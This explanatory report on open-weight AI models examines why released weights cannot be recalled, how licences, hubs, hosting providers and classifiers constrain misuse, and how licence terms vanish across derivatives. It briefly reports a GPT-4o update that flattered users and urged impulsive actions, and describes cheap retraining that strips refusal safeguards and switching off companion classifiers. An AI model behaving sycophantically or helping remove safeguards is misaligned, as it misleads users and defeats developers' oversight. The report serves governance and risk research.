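# Controls on Released AI Models That Reach Compliant Users but Not Determined Attackers

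## Open-weight models and the claim that their defenders cannot respond

An AI language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and a suitable machine can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, describes the different levels of access that developers give to their models. Some developers keep a model entirely to themselves. Others let people use it through an app or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. Others publish the weights, and a few also publish the training data and code. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the data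 and training code, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licence terms.

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has about 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train. The trained model is a file of roughly 65 gigabytes that runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with a copy of such a model and a machine to run it on is a weight holder. Most weight holders have ordinary reasons for wanting a copy, such as adapting the model to a minority language or a specialised job, studying how it works, or keeping confidential data on their own premises.

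A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still respond to misuse, because every request passes through machines it controls. It can log requests and look for patterns of misuse, ban an account, change a filter the same afternoon, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists much the same options in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and concludes that a developer loses them permanently when it releases the weights. Users find prompts that get round the refusals of closed and open models alike, but the developer of a closed model can use these options afterwards.

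*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by comparing two OpenAI releases from 2025. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) late on Sunday night. On Monday they began returning all ChatGPT traffic to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything or know about the change.

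OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger model at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site. If a comparable fault had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the faulty copies would have stayed where they were. In the model card it published on the day of release, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to do damage, and that the company would then have no way to add safeguards or cut anyone off.

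The two cases differ somewhat. The GPT-4o fault harmed people who had not asked for it, and most of them would presumably have welcomed a fix. Many people who downloaded a model would also accept a corrected version, though slowly. The developer's inability to recall a model matters most when the holder prefers the version the developer wants to withdraw.

### The claim and its premises

People conclude from facts like these that attackers can keep improving after a model's weights are public, while the defence built into those weights stays as it was on release day. This static-defender claim rests on four premises.

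1. Copies persist. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back.
2. Nobody can force a copy to update. A fix reaches only the holders who choose to install it.
3. The holder of a copy can modify it, including the parts of its behaviour that the developer trained in as safeguards.
4. Methods of attack improve with time.

Copies of an open-weight model persist after its developer deletes it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removing a model from the main sites is a significant barrier for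 many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get it from someone who kept a copy.

No developer can push an update onto a machine it does not control. Google faced this limit in 2025 when it withdrew its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, after complaints that the model had produced defamatory statements. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, objected that developers had already exported the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the withdrawal did not affect. The letter is a politician's attack on a company, but on this point it accurately describes how open weights work. The number of holders who update voluntarily varies. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) suggests that developers can make a harmful model disappear sooner by offering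 a safer replacement, but this does not influence anyone who wants the harmful one.

The premise about modification is true in one respect, because weights are numbers in a file and anyone who holds the file can change them. How much skill, money and computing a particular change takes depends on the model and the safeguard. Attackers also don't each have to do the work themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which people without that skill can then download and run.

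How far the premise about improving attacks holds depends on how fast methods improve and who gets to use them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for why a fixed defence is at a disadvantage. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and any single defence can cover only finitely many of them. Every fixed defence then misses at least one attack. If the defender instead covers the next attack on the list each round, the defence is still incomplete in every round, but each attack xᵢ stops working from round i onward.

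If that defender publishes its weights at round T, the copies keep a defence that covers only x₁ to x_T, and the next attack on the list works against them indefinitely. This argument requires the list to be endless. If there were finitely many attacks and each had a repair, weights published after the last repair would need no others. The argument also concerns only whether an uncovered attack exists, not how difficult or expensive it is to find one, and people usually state the static-defender claim without specifying which attackers they mean.

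The premises about modification and about improving attacks interact, though the wording of the claim tends to hide this. If holders can already remove a safeguard easily, they don't need better methods, so it doesn't matter whether attacks improve over time. Improvement matters for safeguards that are hard to remove on release day, so the importance of that premise depends largely on how well present safeguards hold.

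### The present state of safeguards trained into weights

Safeguards on open-weight models currently hold up poorly against tampering. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and AISI's 2026 study describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Developers of tougher defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but Casper and colleagues reviewed tests by outside teams and found that the best confirmed figure was only several hundred. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that its developers ran on 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, attributes part of the confusion to studies using different attacks and different measures of success. Even the higher figures might not hinder an attacker much, because Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps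 may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they are unsure how much the need for suitable training data would slow an attacker.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove the model's refusals. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found this filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added afterwards. But the evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which filtering did little for gpt-oss, and another in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well once it was given a textbook or paper. They also report that filtering works better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Once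 the weights are published, the developer cannot filter them again to remove anything it missed.

Removing a safeguard does not necessarily make a model dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the larger model as an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training tools. Its internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's threshold for high capability in either biological and chemical risk or cyber risk. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But gpt-oss dates from August 2025, and the best open-weight models have improved since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts them within 93 days of the proprietary frontier. A developer cannot assume that a new release would produce the same result without testing it.

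Some developers have responded by testing more before they publish. In 2026 Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the risk framework with the research organisation Concordia AI, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 while vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, and published them only after completing its safety evaluations. This lets the developer act while it still controls the weights, but it does not address dangers discovered after publication.

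### What can still act after release

Post-release controls are measures that can still affect how people use a model once its weights are public. Four of them matter most. One is the licence, which sets the terms on which people may run, change and pass on the weights, and often comes with an acceptable-use policy (a list of forbidden uses). OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, along with its own usage policy.

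Hubs, the sites where people upload and download models, have content rules and can delete models that break them. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it can log requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. But its policies apply only to its customers, and anyone with the weights and adequate hardware can run the model themselves.

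A companion classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Anyone running the main model can switch the classifier off, but Tse and colleagues say these classifiers still prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors.

None of the four controls changes weights that people have already downloaded. A licence works only if the user honours it or a court can reach them, and a deletion from a hub needs a moderator to carry it out. The provider has to check its customers, and the firm that builds an app has to leave the classifier running. The controls may still be useful. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open release, makes a similar allowance for refusal training, which may leave a sophisticated actor unaffected "while still binding opportunistic use". But it is unclear what controls that need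 someone's cooperation can do about those who refuse.

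## What it means for a control to bind someone

In this report, a control binds an actor if it changes what that actor does. In the legal sense, a licence binds anyone who has a duty under it, even someone who has never read it. That sense is little help in judging post-release controls, because a duty that nobody acts on prevents no harm.

Scholars of international law draw a similar distinction. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, separates compliance, which is a match between behaviour and a rule, from effectiveness, which is the degree to which the rule brings about the change its makers wanted. For most of their history the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, and the quotas changed very little. (Some of the reports were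 also false, since evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures.)

A hospital that downloads a model whose licence forbids weapons development is in much the same position as the whalers. It complies, but it would not have developed weapons anyway, so the clause does not bind it. The number of users who obey a licence is therefore a poor measure of what the licence achieves. Even a rule that nine users in ten ignore has achieved something if the tenth drops a harmful plan because of it.

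### Consent, exposure, cost and intermediaries

Some people follow a rule because they have agreed to it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the licence as the first legal issue for many organisations considering an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. The terms may restrict commercial use or the volume of use, and a firm that reads them may decide to use a different model. This kind of consent depends on people knowing the terms and taking them seriously. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell's critique of a licence that restricts how AI models may be used, points out that some people and organisations do neither.

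Others follow a rule because they can be found and have something to lose, such as assets, customers or access to a country's market. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well on such people. But suing someone with no money may win little more than a promise to stop. The threat also has to be credible, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which draws on interviews, reports that licences with ethical use restrictions have no legal precedents behind them. It also suggests that developers who rely on these licences may wrongly assume that users are complying.

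A control can also make a model harder to use by requiring more time, money or skill. This works even on people who have not agreed to any terms and cannot be identified. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available, because its developer has published it, from one that is accessible to a particular person, who needs hardware and knowledge to use it. In early 2025, it estimated that the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model, cost at least $256,000, not including servers. Tse and colleagues conclude that, for this reason, the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

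A model that is free to download can still be expensive to use because of the processors it needs, although some smaller models run on a personal computer. The price of processors is not itself a control, because nobody set it to prevent misuse, but a control can add to the expense or effort of using a model. For instance, if a hub deletes a ready-modified model, people have to find another copy or make the modification themselves.

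Renting hardware avoids the purchase price but usually requires an account with a cloud company. That company is an intermediary, and a rule that binds it can affect customers who would not obey the rule themselves. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, an essay on regulating the internet, illustrates this with smoking. A government can ban smoking, but it can also tax cigarettes or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine. Smokers with no respect for the law still pay the higher price. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examines when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented, as with accountants whose clients commit fraud. Hubs and hosting providers are in a comparable position with open-weight models. When one of them removes a model or closes an account, a non-compliant person has less to download or rent.

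Lessig also pointed out that if a government requires a feature in open-source software, users can still reject that part of the design. The same is true of safeguards that come with open weights. It is less true of a rule about whom a cloud company may serve, because a customer cannot edit the company's policy.

### A rule for when an actor goes ahead

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats offending as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected value to them exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. A simplified version for the misuse of a model is that an actor goes ahead when

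p × B > c + q × L

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, B is the benefit if it does, and c is the cost of trying. The chance that someone identifies the actor is q, and L is what the actor then loses. The rule assumes that risk itself neither attracts actors nor puts them off.

The same rule gives different results in three invented cases. A firm considers a use that its licence forbids, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing $50 million in damages and customers. An anonymous hobbyist and a criminal group each want a modified model for some harmful purpose, and a new control raises the cost of getting one from $20 to $800. All three would certainly succeed (p = 1), and for simplicity nobody can identify the hobbyist or the group (q = 0).

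| Actor | Benefit (p × B) | Cost (c) | Expected loss (q × L) | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Firm | $1,000,000 | $20 | $5,000,000 | Stops |
| Hobbyist, before the control | $500 | $20 | $0 | Goes ahead |
| Hobbyist, after the control | $500 | $800 | $0 | Stops |
| Criminal group, before the control | $200,000 | $20 | $0 | Goes ahead |
| Criminal group, after the control | $200,000 | $800 | $0 | Goes ahead |

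Exposure alone stops the firm unless it thinks the chance of detection is below about 2%. The hobbyist has no exposure but would give up the project at any cost above $500. The criminal group would hardly notice the extra $780, which is about 0.4% of its expected gain.

Heavier penalties would not change the results for the hobbyist or the group, because any loss multiplied by a zero chance of identification is zero. Becker found that offenders who are indifferent to risk respond equally to a given percentage rise in the chance of conviction or in the punishment, and that those who enjoy risk respond more to the chance. Neither finding helps when the chance is zero. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes committed with AI agents, describes how a user might avoid identification by hiding behind a proxy or a shell company, or by running an open model that requires no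 account. Investigators would then struggle to find even the prompts that started the crime. A q near zero is therefore plausible for running the model, but less plausible for the whole crime, since a fraudster, for example, still has to collect the money.

The cost in the rule is the time and money that the easiest remaining method requires. If one hub deletes a model but the same file can be found on another with an hour's searching, the deletion adds an hour to the hobbyist's work rather than $780 to their expenses. When a blocked activity moves to another place, tool or method, this is called displacement, and it can cancel most of the time or expense a control would otherwise add.

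Becker allows for consent by letting people differ in their willingness to break the law, not by adding a separate term to the rule. In the inequality above, someone who thinks a use is wrong gets less benefit from it. If that benefit is negative, they don't go ahead even when the use is free and undetectable.

### The argument that these controls bind only the compliant

The usual case against post-release controls has two premises and a conclusion.

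1. Every post-release control works through consent or exposure.
2. A determined weight holder offers neither.
3. So no post-release control binds a determined weight holder.

People have made versions of this argument for several years. *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022), a blog post on early licences of this kind, states it briefly: "Bad actors can and will ignore licences". In July 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the same reasoning to a proposed ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that the ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

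The first premise is unclear about whose consent or exposure it means. With a licence, it can only mean the user's, and the argument is strong, since the terms don't bind in any useful sense a person who ignores them and can't be found. But a hub that deletes a model, or a hosting provider that closes an account, acts because of its own policies or legal exposure, regardless of the attacker's attitude. The premise is therefore false for these intermediaries if it covers only the user's consent and exposure. If it also covers the intermediary's, it may be true, but the conclusion no longer follows, because the intermediary can cooperate even when the attacker refuses to.

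MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants a ban on models that fail a safety assessment. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares the argument to a familiar objection to gun control, then answers that anyone who wanted a banned model would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This strategy has precedent. Movius (2007), in a review of Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?*, says the book's main finding is that governments still regulate the internet by controlling local intermediaries.

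However, MacCarthy overstates how much an attacker depends on these companies. Copies of WizardLM 2 survived after Microsoft deleted it, and an attacker can run a model that fits on one processor without a cloud company. MacCarthy concedes that facilities outside American jurisdiction are a problem and proposes international cooperation to address it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the same problem about AI services in general. Users can move to less scrupulous providers, some perhaps in hostile countries, and a provider with very many customers may find it infeasible to screen them all. It also suggests that even hostile countries might agree to restrict terrorists and some kinds of criminals.

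The first premise also omits cost. Evidence from computer security suggests that costs deter more attackers than a list of possible attacks would imply. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite the many possible attacks. An attacker who learns the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into a bank account with it. But an attacker who targets a million people has to make a profit on average, and finding all their dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reach a related result by considering the cost of developing an exploit, a tool that takes advantage of a software flaw. Their model predicts that mass attackers will prefer simple flaws, use only one per software version and be slow to take up new ones, and data on two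 million attack signatures support it.

These studies are about attackers who work in bulk and mostly for money, so they don't show that a little extra effort or expense deters someone with a particular victim in mind. And if AI makes attacks easier or cheaper to prepare, more of them will become worthwhile.

The second premise, that a determined weight holder neither consents nor is exposed, is closer to the truth, but partly because it describes someone who already has the weights. Controls on downloading and renting cannot affect what that person already has, though they may have delayed the person earlier, and they still affect anyone who has yet to obtain a copy. The premise also wrongly assumes that a determined actor is anonymous. A determined group can still have bank accounts, staff and a rented server, any of which may expose it.

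Post-release controls do not bind someone who already has the weights, hardware and skill, cannot be identified, and expects a gain that is large compared with any burden the controls can add. Such people exist and may be the most dangerous. But many people who ignore a licence do not fit this description. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards.

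Amodei's claim is easier to defend than the general argument. A ban that applies only to American businesses' own use of a model doesn't necessarily change what anyone else can download or rent, so the indirect route and the cost route would both have little effect.

### Compliant, careless, opportunist and determined

Predicting whom a control will bind requires finer categories than people who follow a rule and people who break it. Four types of actor are more useful, though each type describes how someone responds to a particular control, not their fixed character.

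A compliant actor follows the rule because it agrees with it, wants to protect its reputation or could be penalised for breaking it. The firm in the example is compliant even if its managers privately think the licence is absurd, because the expected loss deters them from breaking it. If they moved the same work to an untraceable shell company, the expected loss would fall and the firm might well break the licence, which would make it an opportunist.

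Many people seem to break rules through carelessness rather than for gain. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models on Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, a permissive licence replaced the restrictive terms. Licences written for AI models, which often forbid particular uses, carried over to the application in only 0.4% of cases. An application's own code may have a different licence, but the application is still supposed to include the model's terms.

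People also neglect terms that take almost no effort to follow, so this may not be defiance. Permissive licences require little more than that users pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues later audited models and applications under such licences. Their paper, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), reports that 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. Among applications built on models that had the right documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had their own licence text and copyright notice in order. The developers evidently know how to handle a licence but seem not to think about the one that came with the model.

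Both audits examined documents and not what people did with the models, so they cannot show how many forbidden uses took place. Some of the neglect may also be deliberate rather than careless. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences also tend to become more permissive as people modify one model into another. It attributes this to market and behavioural pressures towards openness that outweigh the fear of legal enforcement. Warning developers about a licence conflict is one way to tell the careless from the opportunists, because careless developers will fix the problem and opportunists will carry on. A fix is often available, since a prototype tool in the 2025 audit could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

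Opportunists will misuse a model if doing so is easy and safe enough. The hobbyist is an opportunist and also a marginal attacker, someone whom a small increase in difficulty or risk would deter. Solaiman and colleagues note that people have used applications built on image models to make intimate pictures of others without their consent. Some of those users would presumably not have installed and configured a model themselves, so removing the application could stop them, even though they never agreed to any rule and the model's weights remain public.

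A determined adversary ignores rules and wants a harmful result enough to bear high costs. The criminal group fits this description when a control costs $800 to get around, but it wants to make money and would give up if the cost passed $200,000. Someone who wants revenge or mass casualties may have no such limit, but may also have only $300 and no technical training. The decision rule assumes that actors can pay any cost that seems worthwhile to them, yet the $800 control would stop this person even though it doesn't stop the criminal group.

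## Licences and acceptable-use policies

The firm in the earlier example gives up a forbidden use because breaking the licence could cost it $50 million. It faces that loss only if the licence applies to it and a court would enforce the terms. Both conditions are doubtful for open-weight models, and the terms are often lost before a model reaches the person who runs it.

### How a use restriction should work

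Licences for AI models take their structure from open-source software licences. Copyright law bars people from copying a program without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission on conditions, such as keeping the author's name on every copy. Anyone who ignores a condition is copying without permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court held that open-source terms can be enforceable conditions of this kind.

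Under a use restriction, the developer lets anyone copy, modify and share the weights, provided they don't use them for harassment or weapons, for example. The licence also requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative (a model made by modifying or merging released weights) to attach the same restrictions. If everyone did so, the developer could sue anyone who broke the restrictions, however many times the weights had changed hands.

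US law treats some licence terms as conditions and others as covenants, which are promises. Breaking a condition can be copyright infringement, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (published in the Indiana Law Journal in 2025) that a copyright suit can enforce only limits tied directly to the copyright permission. A ban on harassment has little to do with copying, so a court might treat it as a covenant even if the licence calls it a condition. The developer could then enforce the ban only against people who had agreed to the licence, whereas copyright applies to everyone.

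### Permissive, community and responsible-AI licences

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost any use, including commercial use, as long as people pass on the licence text and notices.

Meta releases its Llama models under a "community licence" that allows most commercial use but includes an acceptable-use policy. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the policy bans illegal use, child sexual abuse material, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, defamation and unauthorised medical or legal advice, among other things. Other clauses protect Meta's commercial or legal position. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Under the Llama 4 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, people and companies based in the European Union get no licence for the models that handle images as well as text, though end users there may use products that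 contain them. Terms also change between versions. Llama 2 barred people from using its outputs to improve other language models, while Llama 3.1 dropped that rule and required the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama".

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, centre on a list of forbidden uses and are broadly permissive in most other respects. For example, the version that came with the image model Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results.

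| | Permissive (Apache 2.0) | Community (Llama) | Responsible-AI (OpenRAIL-M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Listed in a policy that forms part of the licence | Listed in the licence |
| Commercial limits | None | Separate permission above 700 million monthly users | None |
| What people must pass on | Licence text and notices | Licence terms and, since Llama 3.1, the name | The use restrictions |

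### Weak points in court

A copyright licence has force only if copyright protects the thing it covers. US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without a person's creative control, and a federal appeals court has upheld the rule in a case, described by Penn Libraries, where the applicant had named his "Creativity Machine" as the author. Henderson and Lemley think model weights would probably fail the same test, because although developers choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Weights may also be purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect a procedure or a method of operation.

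Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also an unreadable string of numbers. A compiler translates code that a person wrote, but nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also doubt that a developer could claim copyright in the training data as a collection, since developers mostly don't own the data and gathering whatever is on the web takes little creativity. The software that runs a model is easier to protect, but users can replace it with other software. No court has settled whether copyright protects weights, so a developer that sued over misuse would have to establish that first or rely on contract instead.

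A contract requires agreement, but US courts usually treat reasonable notice of the terms as enough. Meta's official download page requires people to click to accept its terms. But people often re-upload models with the terms altered or missing, and someone who downloads one of these copies hasn't agreed to the original terms.

Suppose Ana accepts the Llama terms and then posts a modified copy of the model without them. Ben downloads the copy and uses it to harass someone. If copyright protects the weights, Ben may be infringing even though he never saw the terms. If Meta has only a contract, it has a claim against Ana for leaving out the terms but none against Ben.

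Even the claim against Ana might fail, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), one appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties was not equivalent to copyright. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought its terms were an attempt to control copying.

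Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to survive under this doctrine. Terms against misuse have a better chance, because a ban on impersonating people, for instance, is more about privacy than copying. Federal hacking law probably wouldn't help a developer. Since Van Buren v. United States (2021), it has covered people who get into parts of a computer system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse something they may lawfully access. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a filter from a downloaded model is not hacking, because the developer already gave the user the whole model.

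Some developers release a model under a permissive licence and publish a separate usage policy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Alibaba did with its Qwen models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves the policy almost no legal room to restrict use. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights with no limits on purpose, lists all the conditions for sharing, and doesn't require users to accept anything. It is hard to see how a second document could withdraw rights the licence has already granted. The Open Source Initiative also doesn't approve licences that restrict fields of use.

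### Attempts at enforcement

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term, which fits the lack of precedent mentioned earlier. Developers had opportunities to do so. For example, the Stable Diffusion licence forbids harassment, and people have used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent.

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The suit relied on California's business law, so it did not depend on who owned the weights or what licence terms anyone had accepted.

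In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests over unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. According to the website AI Productivity, Meta had also sent a legal notice to a small open-source project by May 2026. The claims in the notice were not fully public, and the site was only guessing that the Llama licence was involved.

Large companies can afford to sue, so cost is probably not the only reason they haven't. Henderson and Lemley point out that many AI developers train on material copied from websites, sometimes possibly against those sites' terms, so a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could be used against those developers. Henderson and Lemley also suggest that developers have more commercial reason to enforce rules against competitors than rules against misuse.

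Lawmakers sometimes rely on licences as well. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain providers to include a term that obliges licensees to keep a model's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the model. Because the duty to stop comes from a statute, it might avoid some of the problems with copyright and contract. But the provider still has to find out who removed the labelling ability, and Henderson and Lemley see "very little incentive to comply".

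### How often the terms are there to read

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They read each model's card, the page that describes it, and recorded the model's licence and any acceptable-use policy. Of the models, 425 had an explicit licence and 106 (21.2%) had a use policy. Permissive licences covered 307 models (61.4%), including 223 under Apache 2.0.

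The 21.2% figure excludes Qwen models. Alibaba has a usage policy for those models, but neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would raise the figure to about 40%. The lower number is more useful here, because a policy that users never see can hardly change what they do. The figure also counts models rather than users, so a Llama model with millions of users counts the same as the least popular model in the sample.

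Jewitt and colleagues started their 2025 audit with 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned them. They then checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just name it in a comment. This gave 362,424 links between models and applications where both licences were known, of which 128,568 (35.5%) broke the study's compatibility rules. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the application had a permissive licence but its model had a machine-learning licence, the category that includes most use restrictions.

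The result depends heavily on those rules. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in only 3.2% of links when they applied a compatibility table based on the European Commission's licensing tool. That table was designed for ordinary software and doesn't cover use restrictions on AI models, whereas their own rules require an application to carry the model's terms with it, as these licences do. Still, the 35.5% figure measures missing or incompatible terms, and a court might not find a breach in every case.

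### How restrictions disappear between one model and the next

Developers also make new models from existing ones, sometimes repeatedly. One person might adapt a Llama model to legal work, a second might merge the result with another model, and a third might compress the merged model to run on a laptop. Each of these changes is one derivation step. The model's abilities are passed on in the weights, but the restrictions stay publicly stated only if each person repeats them.

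Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected data on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between models. Starting from 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions, they followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A program classified each model's licence text as restrictive or not. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of those it marked as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of all the restrictive ones.

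The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. If the share starts at 100%, the share left after h steps is approximately

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

The fitted curve gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. It matches the overall data closely (R² = 0.98), though model families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen have somewhat different curves.

Xu and colleagues also found that only 38% of descendants had enough public information after one step for an outsider to work out which terms applied. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. Where the terms could not be worked out, the main reason was missing licence information.

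Merging a restricted model with an unrestricted one seems to make a permissive licence slightly more likely. The merged model had a permissive licence in 6.6% of these cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parent models had restrictions. The models' ages may explain part of the difference.

For comparison, the study looked at PyPI, a collection of Python software in which packages list the other packages they depend on. It started with packages under the GPL, which requires derived software to keep the same terms, and scored how strict the licences were further down the chain. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. The comparison is rough because the two measures are different, but licence restrictions seem to weaken about as much in software as in AI models at the first step, and the difference appears only at later steps.

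A hub could require people to state a licence when they upload a model. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, copying a parent model's terms to its descendants didn't help outsiders trace terms any deeper unless the hub did so for more than half of the models with missing information. Many chains begin with a model that has no stated terms, so there is nothing to copy. Requiring every model to have a declared licence worked better. With 75% enforcement, the point at which outsiders could no longer determine the terms of at least 80% of models moved from seven steps to about 20 on average. Part of this improvement results from how the simulation was set up, because it labelled a model as restrictive when it had no ancestor with clear terms.

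These figures measure what people disclose, not how many misused a model, and a legal duty may still apply even if someone failed to mention it. But the lost terms matter most for people a licence might influence, since a determined adversary would have ignored them anyway. A careful company that adopts a model three steps from the original might have obeyed a restriction, but in about four cases out of five it has none to read.

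Permissive licences demand much less of users but have a similar problem. Jewitt and colleagues note in their 2026 audit that users who leave out the licence text or notices can find themselves not covered by the licence at all. Most models under such licences lack the text, so many well-meaning users may technically be in breach of terms that were never meant to prevent misuse. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright doesn't cover weights, many of these breaches would have no legal effect.

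### Commercial clauses and the Llama military case

Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and this clause is more likely to work than a ban on misuse. Only a few companies are that large, and Meta can identify them from public figures. They have lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect, and they can pay for permission or use another model. The evidence that they obey is mostly indirect, since a company that decides against using Llama has little reason to announce it.

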